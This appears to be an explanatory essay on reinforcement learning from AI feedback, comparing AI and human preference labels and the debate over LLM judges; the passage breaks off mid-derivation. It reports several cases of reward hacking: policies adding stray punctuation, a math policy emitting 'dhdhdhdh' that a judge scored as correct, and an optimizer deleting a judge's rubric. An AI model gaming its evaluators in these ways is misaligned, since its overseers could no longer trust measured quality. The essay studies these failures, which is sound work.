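# AI feedback as a training signal: whether a labeler's alignment carries over, whether a model can improve itself, and whether a language model can assign the reward directly

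## How a language model takes the place of a human rater

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is a way of training one language model on the judgments of another. The model being trained (the policy) answers a prompt, a second model (the AI labeler) picks the better of two answers, and thousands of these judgments go into a score that the policy learns to raise. RLAIF follows an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but replaces the human rater with a model. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in December 2022, in the same paper as Constitutional AI, a procedure in which a model revises its own answers against a list of written principles. RLAIF is the general method and doesn't require such a list, though many readers took the two names for the same thing, according to Interconnects' *Beyond human data*, a 2023 newsletter post.

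Interest in AI feedback comes partly from a wider problem, scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives the two usual definitions. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues defined it as the problem of making good use of limited human oversight in training. Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in 2022, were concerned with how to supervise systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same two problems for a reviewer, where a system either works faster than a person can check it or works outside that person's expertise. An AI labeler relieves the shortage of reviewers almost by definition. It is much less clear whether it helps with work that people cannot judge, since somebody still has to find out whether the labeler is right. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*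 (2026) credits Constitutional AI only with showing that written principles can *partially* substitute for continuous human judgment.

Human ratings are scarce for practical reasons. Nathan Lambert writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that getting the most out of human data takes hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions. The vendors who organize raters cannot keep up with demand, so they favor large accounts and famous customers. A small contract might cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks, and the buyer will probably have to throw away a good share of the early batches. Comparisons teach a model most when the answers in them come from that model or a closely related one, so a new model calls for new comparisons. Raters also differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement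 Learning from Human Feedback*.

A language model has none of these supply problems, but early models were not reliable enough to produce good training data. In *Lecture 7* of his course on the subject, Lambert puts Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo in that group and dates the success of model-made training data to the arrival of models of GPT-4's class. The chapter summary from Manning, the publisher of Lambert's book, gives a rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but does not remove a bias that every label shares. Lambert says the exact balance of human and AI data in the newest models is unknown.

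### The pipeline with human raters

RLHF has three stages, and RLAIF keeps all of them.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train a pretrained model on example answers until it follows instructions and writes in the right format. The resulting SFT model is the starting point for later stages and the baseline they have to beat. But good example answers are expensive, and for qualities like tone or harmlessness, there is often no single correct answer to imitate. Liu and colleagues point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

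So the second stage collects comparisons. For a prompt $x$, the SFT model (or several models) produces two answers, and a rater picks one. Call the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$. A reward model $r_\phi$, usually a language model with its output layer swapped for one that gives a single number, then learns to score winners above losers. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a rater preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

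$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Making the observed choices as probable as possible under this assumption is the same as minimizing the average negative log of that quantity:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,[\log \sigma(\Delta)], \qquad \Delta = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

If the two scores are equal, the pair contributes a loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls to about 0.13 if the winner scores 2 points higher than the loser, and rises to about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The scores have no absolute meaning, since adding 100 to all of them doesn't change the loss.

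The third stage is the reinforcement learning proper. The policy $\pi_\theta$ starts as a copy of the SFT model, writes answers, receives a score for each from the reward model, and shifts toward answers that score well. The objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{SFT}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the SFT model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving. The penalty is needed because the reward model only estimates what people want, and a policy trained to raise that estimate will exploit its errors. This is called reward hacking, where the measured reward rises without the improvement in quality it is supposed to reflect. Liu and colleagues mention repetitive, wordy and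 stylistically exaggerated answers among the symptoms.

One can write down the policy that this objective is aiming at. It gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{SFT}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$$

In other words the training reweights answers that the SFT model could already have given. With $\beta = 0.05$, a reward advantage of only 0.1 multiplies an answer's odds by $e^2$, about 7, and it does so whether the advantage is real or an error of the reward model. (Direct preference optimization, or DPO, a popular shortcut from 2023, exploits this same formula to train the policy on the comparisons themselves, with no separate reward model.)

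### What changes when a model does the labeling

When a language model replaces the human rater, only the source of the comparisons changes. Liu and colleagues describe this as replacing the probability that a human prefers one answer with the probability that an AI proxy does. Anthropic's paper mixed human and AI preferences and did not compare the two directly. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google Research made that comparison in *RLAIF* (2023), but only for summarization. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), the fuller version that appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), added two dialogue tasks.

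The labeler is an off-the-shelf model with no special training as a judge. Its prompt starts with instructions, sometimes followed by a few worked examples, then gives the text and the two candidates, and ends with "Preferred Summary=" for the labeler to complete. For summarization, the instructions closely follow those OpenAI wrote for its human raters, and they define coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Before giving its verdict, the labeler writes a short rationale, which averages 61 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and is added to the prompt.

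Lee and colleagues compute the labeler's preference from its next-token probabilities rather than from text it writes. They take the log probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2", which stand for the two candidates, and apply a softmax, which rescales the two probabilities to sum to one. If "1" has a probability of 0.45 and "2" has 0.05, with the rest spread over other tokens, the preference for the first candidate is 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. This soft label records the labeler's degree of confidence as well as its choice.

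The order of the candidates affects which one the labeler prefers. Lee and colleagues had each model label every pair of summaries twice, swapping their order the second time. PaLM 2 L, the largest labeler they tried, favored the same position both times in 18% of cases, and the smallest, PaLM 2 XS, did so in 56%. To reduce this bias, they run every pair in both orders and average the results.

Suppose the labeler gives answer A 0.9 when A is listed first and 0.4 when A is listed second. The average is (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65, so the final label is 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B. This pair shows position bias, because the labeler favored whichever answer came first, giving A 0.9 on the first pass and B 0.6 on the second. Averaging turns a seemingly confident preference for A into a mild one, but it cannot add information that is missing from the labeler's scores. If a labeler always gave 0.9 to the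 first answer, both answers in every pair would average 0.5, and the reward model would learn only that all answers are equally good.

Soft labels require a small change to the reward model's loss. Write $d$ for A's score minus B's. The loss on the example pair is then

$$-0.65\,\log\sigma(d) - 0.35\,\log\sigma(-d)$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(d) = 0.65$, that is, at a score difference of about 0.62. A hard label for A would have kept pushing the difference upward without limit. From here on, the reward model feeds the policy exactly as it does in RLHF.

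### The comparison between human and AI labels

In the main experiments, PaLM 2 L did the labeling and PaLM 2 XS was the policy, so a much stronger model was judging a weaker one. Both models date from 2023 and are far behind current systems. Lee and colleagues note that training a reward model on such labels can count as a form of distillation, the transfer of a large model's abilities to a small one. This makes the main result weaker evidence that a model can improve itself. They also ran a version with a labeler the same size as the policy.

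The summarization task used about 123,000 Reddit posts and about 92,000 human comparisons that OpenAI had collected. The helpfulness and harmlessness tasks used Anthropic's dialogue datasets, each with more than 40,000 training examples. For each task, the team trained one reward model on human labels and another on AI labels, then trained a policy against each with $\beta = 0.05$.

To choose the final checkpoint of each policy, Lee and colleagues took four candidates with high reward, had an off-the-shelf language model compare their answers with the SFT model's, and inspected about a dozen examples by hand. An AI judge therefore had some influence on the RLHF policy too. The experiment still cleanly compares human and AI preference labels, but it is a slightly less clean comparison of a wholly human pipeline with a wholly artificial one.

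Three human raters then independently assessed each of about 2,000 items, which consisted of a prompt and answers from the different policies. For summarization and helpfulness, they ranked the answers to give a win rate, or how often they preferred one policy's answer to another's. For harmlessness, they marked each answer as harmful or harmless. The raters' agreement, measured by Kendall's W, ranged from 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect.

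| Task and measure | As rated | Length-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization: RLAIF preferred to SFT | 71% | 59% |
| Summarization: RLHF preferred to SFT | 73% | 61% |
| Summarization: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpfulness: RLAIF preferred to SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: RLHF preferred to SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmlessness: harmless answers, RLAIF | 88% | 91% |
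| Harmlessness: harmless answers, RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| Harmlessness: harmless answers, SFT | 64% | 64% |

AI and human feedback perform about equally well on summarization and helpfulness. The gap between 71% and 73% is not statistically significant, and raters split evenly in the head-to-head comparison. On harmlessness, the policy trained on AI feedback does clearly better, scoring 88% against 76% for the policy trained on human feedback and 64% for the SFT model.

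The right-hand column adjusts the results for length. Raters tend to like longer answers, and reinforcement learning had lengthened the summaries, which averaged 164 characters for RLAIF and 161 for RLHF, against 132 for SFT. Lee and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic regression that predicts the raters' choice from the ratio of the two lengths, and used it to estimate the win rate for summaries of equal length. For harmlessness, where there are no pairs, they used the SFT model's average length as the reference point. They call the method imperfect because it assumes that the regression captures how length and preference relate.

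After the correction for length, human and AI feedback remain tied, but their summarization gains over SFT are much smaller. RLAIF's win rate falls from 71% to 59%, so quoting only the first figure overstates the gain. Relative to an even split of 50%, RLAIF's margin shrinks from 21 points to 9, and RLHF's from 23 to 11. If the regression is roughly right, length accounted for more than half of the raters' preference for these summaries over SFT's. On helpfulness, the correction lowers the win rates by only two or three points.

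The SFT baseline in summarization was also fairly easy to beat. It had learned from summaries that Reddit users wrote for their own posts, and in the 2023 version of the study, raters preferred the RLAIF summaries to those human-written references 79% of the time (80% for RLHF). A later training stage can look good because the model it is compared with imitates mediocre examples. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* raises a related doubt about whether the reinforcement learning step is worth its complexity when the feedback comes from a model.

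The RLHF and RLAIF policies had equal win rates, but their summaries differed. Lee and colleagues read through them and found that the RLHF policy seemed more prone to invent plausible details, while the RLAIF policy sometimes wrote less coherent or less grammatical text. In one case, the RLHF policy gave the author's age as 20, which the post neither stated nor implied. The inspection was informal and included no counts. Both policies had also learned to add stray periods or spaces at the end of a summary, possibly a small instance of reward hacking, and the team removed these before the human evaluation.

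On held-out human comparisons, reward models trained on human labels picked the human-preferred answer more often than those trained on AI labels: 79.3% against 74.2% for summarization, 76.0% against 67.8% for helpfulness, and 72.1% against 69.7% for harmlessness. Part of the gap exists because the test labels come from the same source as the human training labels. Surprisingly, the reward models trained on AI labels still produced policies that were just as good on two tasks and better on the third.

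Lee and colleagues estimated that labeling one pair of summaries costs $0.06 with an AI labeler and $0.67 with a human. These are 2023 prices, and the AI figure is based on GPT-4, although a PaLM 2 model did the labeling. Each pair needs two passes, one for each order, and each pass reads 830 tokens at $0.03 per thousand and writes 61 tokens at $0.06 per thousand, for a total of $0.057. The human figure assumes 304 words of reading at Google Cloud's annotation rate of about $0.11 per 50 words. For a dataset of 92,000 pairs, the totals would be a little over $5,000 with AI and about $62,000 with humans. The estimate leaves out the training of raters, the higher price of experts and the work of setting up the AI labeler. Token prices are likely to change, so the method of calculation, and perhaps the order of magnitude, will stay useful longer than the exact figures.

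### Four open questions, and two meanings of "labeler alignment"

The 2023 version of the study ended with a list of questions for later work. The ICML version added a first experiment on each, mostly on summarization, but these were too few to support general conclusions.

One question is whether a labeler that agrees more closely with people trains a better policy. The reward models above show that a closer match with human labels at one point in the pipeline need not give a better policy at the end. Another question is whether a labeler no larger than the policy can improve it, and in particular whether a model can learn from its own judgments, when there is no stronger model to distill from. A third is how well the labeler's own score works as the reward, without a reward model. This would avoid the errors that a reward model adds in imitating the labeler, but the labeler would have to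 run throughout training. Finally, human and AI labels together might work better than either alone if their errors are different enough, and the rule of thumb about noise and bias gives some reason to hope so.

The question about agreement needs a warning about words. What Lee and colleagues call "AI labeler alignment" is a plain agreement rate. They convert each soft label to a choice (0.65 for A becomes "A"), compare it with the human rater's choice on the same pair, and count the matches:

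$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{AI choice}_i = \text{human choice}_i\big]$$

With the prompt Lee and colleagues chose for summarization, PaLM 2 L agreed with the human rater on 78.0% of pairs. The OpenAI team that built the dataset had estimated that human raters agree with one another 73–77% of the time. The labeler therefore looks about as good as a person, although Lee and colleagues tested it on pairs where the human rater had been fairly confident, which are presumably easier.

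In AI safety, "alignment" more often refers to a system's own values or goals, including what it would favor in cases that no rater has looked at. A labeler's rate of agreement with people on Reddit summaries is very weak evidence about those values. Two labelers could each agree with people on 78% of pairs, yet one might make its mistakes at random while the other always errs toward the more flattering summary. With enough labels, the first labeler's mistakes would largely cancel out, but the second's would train the policy to flatter.

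## Four views of what AI feedback can do

Researchers disagree about how much harm a labeler's errors do and about who or what should catch them. Some expect AI labels to replace most human ones and models to improve by training on their own judgments. Others think a model labeling its own answers can only bring out what it already knows. Still others want the model's verdict checked against something outside it, such as a test run or a measured outcome, before it becomes a reward. And some would split the labeling between people and models, because the two make different mistakes. These views overlap. Google DeepMind employs people behind three of the four, and several of the papers below support more than one.

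### AI labels can replace most human labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee and colleagues found that larger labelers agree with people more often, and they suggest that still larger ones may produce even better labels. The usual form of RLAIF uses the labeler only to label the preference dataset, so even a very large model need not be prohibitively expensive. They also hypothesize that closer agreement with people leads to better policies. If both ideas hold, training labels improve whenever the underlying models do, without the need to recruit more raters. In high-stakes fields such as medicine, law and employment, however, Lee and colleagues would treat carefully trained human experts as the gold standard, because an off-the-shelf model can pass its biases on to the policy.

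Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, go further and treat human ratings as a limit on how good a model can become. They write that "to achieve superhuman agents, future models require superhuman feedback". They object that in ordinary RLHF, the level of human performance may cap what the reward model learns, and that the reward model stops learning once the policy's training begins.

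In Yuan and colleagues' method, a model writes several answers to a new prompt and scores each one out of five against a written rubric. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a training pair. Training on many such pairs with DPO produces the next model, which then judges its own answers. Applying a rubric requires following instructions, so they hypothesize that a model that gets better at following instructions also becomes a better judge. A better judge would then pick better pairs for training the next model. They expect the effect to level off in practice, and they leave open whether reward hacking can occur.

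It would be hard to tell if AI feedback became superhuman. Yuan and colleagues evaluate their judge model by how often it ranks answers the way people do. Rising agreement is good evidence that the model is approaching human performance, but it can't show that the model has surpassed it, because a better judge would be marked wrong wherever it was right and the human raters were wrong.

In their survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) describe the same ceiling in terms of the training signal. Once a model matches its supervisors, their feedback may carry too little information to improve it further. Yang and colleagues would like people only to start the process, after which the model gathers data, selects what to learn from, trains and evaluates itself. But they define self-improvement broadly, as a loop that runs without continuing human annotation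 and whose rounds build on one another. The loop can include separate teacher models, verifiers and reward models. A model that learns from unit tests (small programs that check whether code works) would qualify, so one could accept their whole program and still distrust a model's opinion of its own work.

### A model can only bring out what it already knows

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) starts from the puzzle of how a model could improve by training on its own judgments. By the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, processing data can't add information to it. A model that trains on its own answers, ranked by its own scores, should therefore gain no new information.

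Their explanation is that a model has knowledge it cannot easily reach. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a few seconds. Similarly, a model may recognize a good answer that it would seldom produce at the first attempt. Training it toward the answers it scores highly makes it produce such answers more readily. Huang and colleagues call this sharpening, and they say the scores could come from a model acting as a judge. On this account, training saves the computation of a search that the model could, in principle, have carried out every time.

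*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure of this idea, called the generation-verification gap. It is roughly how much the average quality of a model's answers improves when you keep only the ones the model itself scores well. If the scores are no better than chance, the selected answers are no better than the rest, and training on them should not improve the model. The paper reports that the gap was absent in nearly all tests of the smallest models, and that repeated rounds of self-training eliminated it in larger ones.

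Neither group opposes self-labeling. Song and colleagues give practical reasons for it: human annotation is expensive, it may offer little signal where models outperform people, and the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to provide labels. A model's existing knowledge may also be substantial. Even Yuan and colleagues, who hope for superhuman feedback, saw little benefit in mathematics and logical reasoning, and concluded that their current method mainly helps a model use what it already knows better.

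The information limit still leaves room for very large gains in ability. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and already determine the best move in every position, so in the technical sense a perfect player has no information that the rules lack. But those moves are hard to work out. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, point to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and found strategies that changed how people play.

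The judge's accuracy is probably the tighter limit in practice. A model that is confidently wrong about something will give high scores to answers that repeat the error, and training on those scores will make it more likely to produce them. AlphaZero did not have this problem, because the rules of the game determined who had won.

### The verdict needs a check from outside the model

Silver and Sutton want to use rewards of that kind well beyond board games. Sutton, a Turing Award winner, heads DeepMind's lab in Alberta, and Silver, his former doctoral student, leads reinforcement learning at DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert decides whether an answer is good before anyone has acted on it. An agent trained this way cannot discover strategies that the rater does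 not appreciate.

They would instead use grounded rewards, which are signals the environment returns after the agent acts. A fitness assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate, a language tutor from exam results, and an agent looking for stronger materials from tensile strength. They cite AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a formal proving system.

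The essay is about human raters, but its objection also applies to AI labelers. An AI labeler that reads two answers and picks one is judging them before their consequences are known, and it learned what a good answer looks like largely from human writing. Silver and Sutton warn that without grounding, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

Silver and Sutton still let people supply rewards. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it tasted good is supplying a grounded reward, while an expert who approves the recipe on paper is not. Users could also say how satisfied they are, and the system could use this to adjust which measurements count toward the reward. Some correction like this seems necessary, because a policy can exploit a measurement just as it can exploit a judge. For example, a tutor rewarded for exam results can raise them by drilling students on past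 papers. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals includes likes and profit, and a system that pursued only one of these might not be good for its users.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, objects that a judge with billions of parameters may give sensible scores to text like its training data, but reinforcement learning keeps leading the policy to text unlike that data. "You will find adversarial examples for your LLM judges, almost guaranteed," he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. An adversarial example is an input on which a model goes badly wrong, in this case nonsense that earns a high score. Karpathy described a run in which a model learning mathematics suddenly began to earn perfect scores. Its solutions started normally and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge rated as certainly correct.

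Developers can add that string to the judge's training data with a score of zero, but the new judge will have its own adversarial examples, and Karpathy isn't sure they become much harder to find. He guesses that training against a judge might work for 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000. He gave those figures off the cuff, and they surely depend on the setup, including the strength of the KL penalty.

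This difficulty mostly goes away where a program can check the answer. In a year-end review excerpted by Simon Willison (2025), Karpathy considers reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which relies on such programs, the major new training stage of 2025. He has also contrasted unit tests, which either pass or fail, with writing, which is much harder to judge (reposted in Willison 2026). In 2023, Interconnects had proposed the name "reinforcement learning from computational feedback" for training on any computed signal. That category includes both AI labelers and unit tests, among other scoring functions.

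Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a similar problem in commercial systems that rewrite their prompts to score better, without changing the model's weights. In one system, an optimizer edited the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and kept whichever version produced ratings closest to a set of reference ratings. One edit replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose with no ratings, and the evaluation code filled in a 3 for every missing score. Measured error fell because a constant 3 was closer to the average reference rating than the judge's earlier 4s and 5s.

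Wahi points out that a search for the highest score selects the evaluator errors that raise the score, so repeating the loop does not average them out. Wahi would therefore make the judge an advisor instead of the final authority. The system applies a change only if it passes a set of mechanical checks and the judge approves, so the judge cannot override a failed check. It keeps the change only if the measured pass rate does not fall.

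The deleted rubric counts slightly against this position. That change passed an automatic comparison with reference ratings, partly because of a careless default in the code, and no judge was involved in approving it. A check that can't be persuaded can therefore still be wrong. Wahi also calls language-model judges the only scalable option for evaluating meaning, and openly relies on one. A model supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54 code directories, because there would otherwise have been no benchmark.

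*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, provides the broadest support for outside checks. It ranks training signals from formal verifiers, whose verdicts come with guarantees, down to a model's unaided assessment of itself, and reports that stronger signals go with stronger demonstrated self-improvement. Self-training works in code and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and degrades where no program can. This is the survey's interpretation of the literature, not a controlled comparison, and about three-quarters of the papers date from 2026, so there has been little time to replicate them.

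### People and models make different mistakes

Many judgments, such as whether a sentence in a chatbot's answer is factually accurate, can't be checked mechanically. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built an AI rater that searches the web for evidence on such sentences. It was more accurate overall than the human raters they recruited, but the humans did better on sentences where its confidence was low. The team therefore accepts the AI rater's verdict when its confidence is high and sends the remaining sentences to people.

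An invented example shows how a less accurate rater can help. Suppose a model rates 100 sentences. It gets 76 right of the 80 it is sure about and 11 right of the 20 it is unsure about, for a total of 87. People get 75% right on both kinds, so they would score 75 on their own. If they rate only the 20 unsure cases, they get 15 right, and the combined total rises to 91. But if people also find those 20 cases hard and get only 10 right, the combined total is 86, slightly worse than the model alone.

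The case for dividing the work therefore depends on two conditions that Jain and colleagues name. The model's confidence has to track its accuracy, and its errors have to be at least partly independent of people's. If the model is confidently wrong, the scheme fails because nobody sends those cases to a person.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) mentions two other ways to combine human and AI feedback. One is to have both people and models rate every example and then merge the ratings. The other is to give human raters an AI assistant that critiques the answer they are rating. A rater who sees a persuasive explanation from the assistant may defer to it and repeat the model's mistakes, which defeats the purpose of having a human rater. Jain and colleagues found it safer to show raters the search results and evidence without the model's verdict.

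As models improve, people may outperform them in fewer cases. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that people find it harder to contribute when the AI alone already outperforms them, and they expect any good division of labor to need continual adjustment. They also measure the accuracy of the labels, not the quality of a policy trained on them, which is what matters to a developer. Lee and colleagues' results show that label accuracy does not always predict policy quality.

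### Where the views agree, and where they part

These views are largely compatible. The argument that self-training adds no information concerns a model that labels its own answers, not one trained on labels from a larger model, which Lee and colleagues used for their main results. Tests and proof checkers suit tasks that have a checkable answer, and nobody quoted here would prefer a judge's opinion to a sound proof. The same developer could test code by running it, have a large model label most conversations, and pay people to review the cases where that model's labels are uncertain.

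The four views differ mainly on open-ended work such as summaries, advice and tone. All the tasks in the comparison between RLAIF and RLHF are of this kind. Nothing outside the model can settle whether a summary is good, except perhaps the later reaction of someone who relied on it. Developers therefore have to decide how far to trust a model's judgment on such work, and for how long.

The table shows what each view implies for the four open questions. Lee and colleagues made the predictions about agreement and direct scoring in the second column, but many of the other entries are inferences from the arguments above.

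| Question | AI labels can replace human ones | Self-labeling brings out existing knowledge | Verdicts need an outside check | People and models should share the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a labeler that agrees better with people train a better policy? | Yes, as a rule | Only if it is also better at ranking the policy's own answers | At first, but hard training seeks out the remaining errors | It depends on where the errors fall, which an average hides |
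| Can a labeler no larger than the policy improve it? | Yes, and the judge may improve as well | Yes, if it judges better than it writes, until that advantage runs out | Reliably only where something else can check the answers | Yes on cases it judges well, with people taking the others |
| Can the labeler's score serve directly as the reward? | Yes, and this avoids the errors of a separate reward model | Yes, within the limits of what the labeler knows | Only for short runs, or with checks that can overrule it | Only where the labeler's confidence is reliable |
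| Do human and AI labels together beat either alone? | Not by much, once the labeler is good enough | Yes, if people know things that the model does not | Somewhat, but human verdicts are also prejudgments | Yes, if each gets the cases it judges better |

Two of these cells need qualifying. Lee and colleagues saw no improvement from combining human and AI labels over human labels alone, but they think other setups might show one, so they are less firm on this point than the table suggests. Sending doubtful cases to people is awkward when the labeler's score is the reward, because the policy produces new answers throughout training, and training would have to wait for a person to read the doubtful ones.

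Many experiments cannot distinguish between the views because their predictions coincide early on. If one round of self-labeling improves a model, the result is consistent with both the hope that models can bootstrap and the claim that the model is drawing on hidden knowledge. The difference should appear in later rounds and on tasks where the model was a poor judge to begin with. A short, successful training run against a judge's score is also consistent with all the views. Testing Karpathy's prediction requires training long enough for the policy to have a chance to find the judge's weaknesses, then having someone other than that judge rate the result. A fair test of mixing human and AI labels would hold the budget fixed, since adding human labels to AI labels also increases the total number of labels.

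The most telling test of the agreement view would compare policies trained by two labelers with equal agreement rates, one that makes random errors and one that favors flattering answers. If the agreement rate is all a developer needs to know, the two policies should be equally good. On any of the other three views, they could easily differ.

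## Whether a labeler that agrees better with people trains a better policy

A developer can cheaply measure how often an AI labeler agrees with people by running it on answer pairs that people have already rated and counting the matches. Measuring how well the labeler trains a policy is much more expensive, because the developer has to train one on its labels and then pay people to rate the policy's answers. If agreement reliably predicted those ratings, developers could usually skip the second test.

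The agreement rate depends only on which answer the labeler chose, not on its confidence, so a label of 0.51 counts as much as one of 0.99.

No labeler can agree with human raters on every pair, because the raters disagree with one another. Suppose two raters agree on 75% of pairs, the middle of OpenAI's estimated range for its summaries, and each departs from the majority view independently and equally often. Each rater then sides with the majority about 85% of the time, so a labeler that always sided with the majority would agree with a rater on about 85% of pairs. The maximum is probably higher for the summarization figures below, because they cover only pairs on which the human rater felt confident.

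### What raises agreement

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the labeler's size had the biggest effect on how often it agreed with people. On summarization, PaLM 2 L agreed with them on 78.0% of pairs, the mid-sized PaLM 2 S on 73.8% and PaLM 2 XS on 62.7%.

Position bias probably explains a good part of this gap. In the swapped-order test described earlier, XS chose the same position in both orders on 56% of pairs, S on 21% and L on 18%. If the averaged labels on those pairs were no better than coin flips, XS, S and L would have to agree with people on about 79%, 80% and 84% of the remaining pairs to reach their overall rates, and the gap between smallest and largest would shrink from 15 points to 5. This calculation is rough because the averaged labels carry some information, and the pairs on which a labeler chooses the same answer in both orders are probably easier.

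The wording of the prompt mattered less. The table gives PaLM 2 L's agreement with people under some of the prompts Lee and colleagues tried. The basic prompt is just a question about which answer is better, while the detailed one resembles the instructions that human raters receive.

| Prompt | Summarization | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Basic, two worked examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
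| Basic, rationale first | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, rationale first | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, rationale first, two worked examples | 76.8% | 67.4% | 69.2% |

Each figure comes from 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, so the sampling error is around 0.7 or 0.8 points and some of these differences may be noise. Asking for a rationale before the verdict (chain-of-thought prompting) helped on summarization with either set of instructions, but on the dialogue tasks it made a clear difference only with the basic instructions.

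Adding worked examples to the prompt improved the labeler's agreement with people only on harmlessness, although examples often help language models. Eight examples added to the detailed summarization prompt cut agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. To rule out an unlucky choice of examples, Lee and colleagues tried ten random ones, one at a time, with the basic prompt. The best gave 76.1%, the same as with no example. They suspect that the labeler could already do the task and that the examples were a distraction.

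Self-consistency, a technique that samples several rationales and averages the resulting verdicts, also lowered the labeler's agreement with people. With sixteen rationales, agreement was 76.2% at a sampling temperature of 0.3 (a little randomness) and 72.8% at 1.0 (a lot), compared with 78.0% for a single rationale generated with no randomness. Using four rationales instead of sixteen changed the result by at most 0.4 points. If the errors in the rationales had been independent, averaging sixteen should have removed more of them than averaging four, so the labeler seems to have made much the same mistakes each time.

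### Conflicting results within one study

Lee and colleagues tested their hypothesis about agreement by training two summarization policies that differed only in the prompt used to produce their labels. The table shows this experiment alongside their other results with AI labels for summarization. Figures in parentheses are corrected for length.

| Labels | Agreement with people | Reward model accuracy | Policy preferred to SFT | Preferred head-to-head |
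|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L, basic prompt | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% (59%) | 41% (45%) |
| PaLM 2 L, detailed prompt with rationale | 78.0% | 74.2% | 67% (63%) | 59% (55%) |
| The same labels, main comparison with RLHF | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71% (59%) | – |
| PaLM 2 XS, detailed prompt with rationale | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% (59%) | – |

The head-to-head result supports the hypothesis. Labels that agreed with people 1.9 points more often produced a policy that raters preferred 59% of the time, a statistically significant lead, although correcting for length roughly halves that lead. But the reward model trained on the basic prompt's labels predicted held-out human choices better (77.9% against 74.2%), so a developer who compared only the reward models would have picked the prompt that produced the worse policy.

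The small labeler's results are even harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. PaLM 2 XS agreed with people 15 points less often than PaLM 2 L, yet raters preferred its policy to the SFT baseline 68% of the time, against 71% with the large labeler. The difference has a p-value of 0.07, meaning that a gap at least this big would appear about 7% of the time if the two policies were equally good. That doesn't prove they are equal, but after the correction for length, both win rates are 59%. If a 1.9-point advantage in agreement explains a 59% win rate, a 15-point deficit should have hurt the small labeler's policy far more than it did.

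I would not put much weight on any single row, to use the ordinary caution of anyone reading four training results.

Labels from the detailed prompt led to a 71% win rate over SFT in one evaluation and 67% in another, a gap as large as the difference in win rate between the two prompts. Lee and colleagues note that their test compares only two policies. The prompts also differ both in their instructions and in whether they request a rationale, and either difference could have affected the labeler's confidence, which the agreement rate does not measure.

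### Random and systematic errors

A simple model of labeling errors shows how a labeler with poor agreement might still teach well. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$, and the labeler chooses as people do except that it reverses the choice at random in a fraction $e$ of cases. It then picks A with probability

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

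$$q - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

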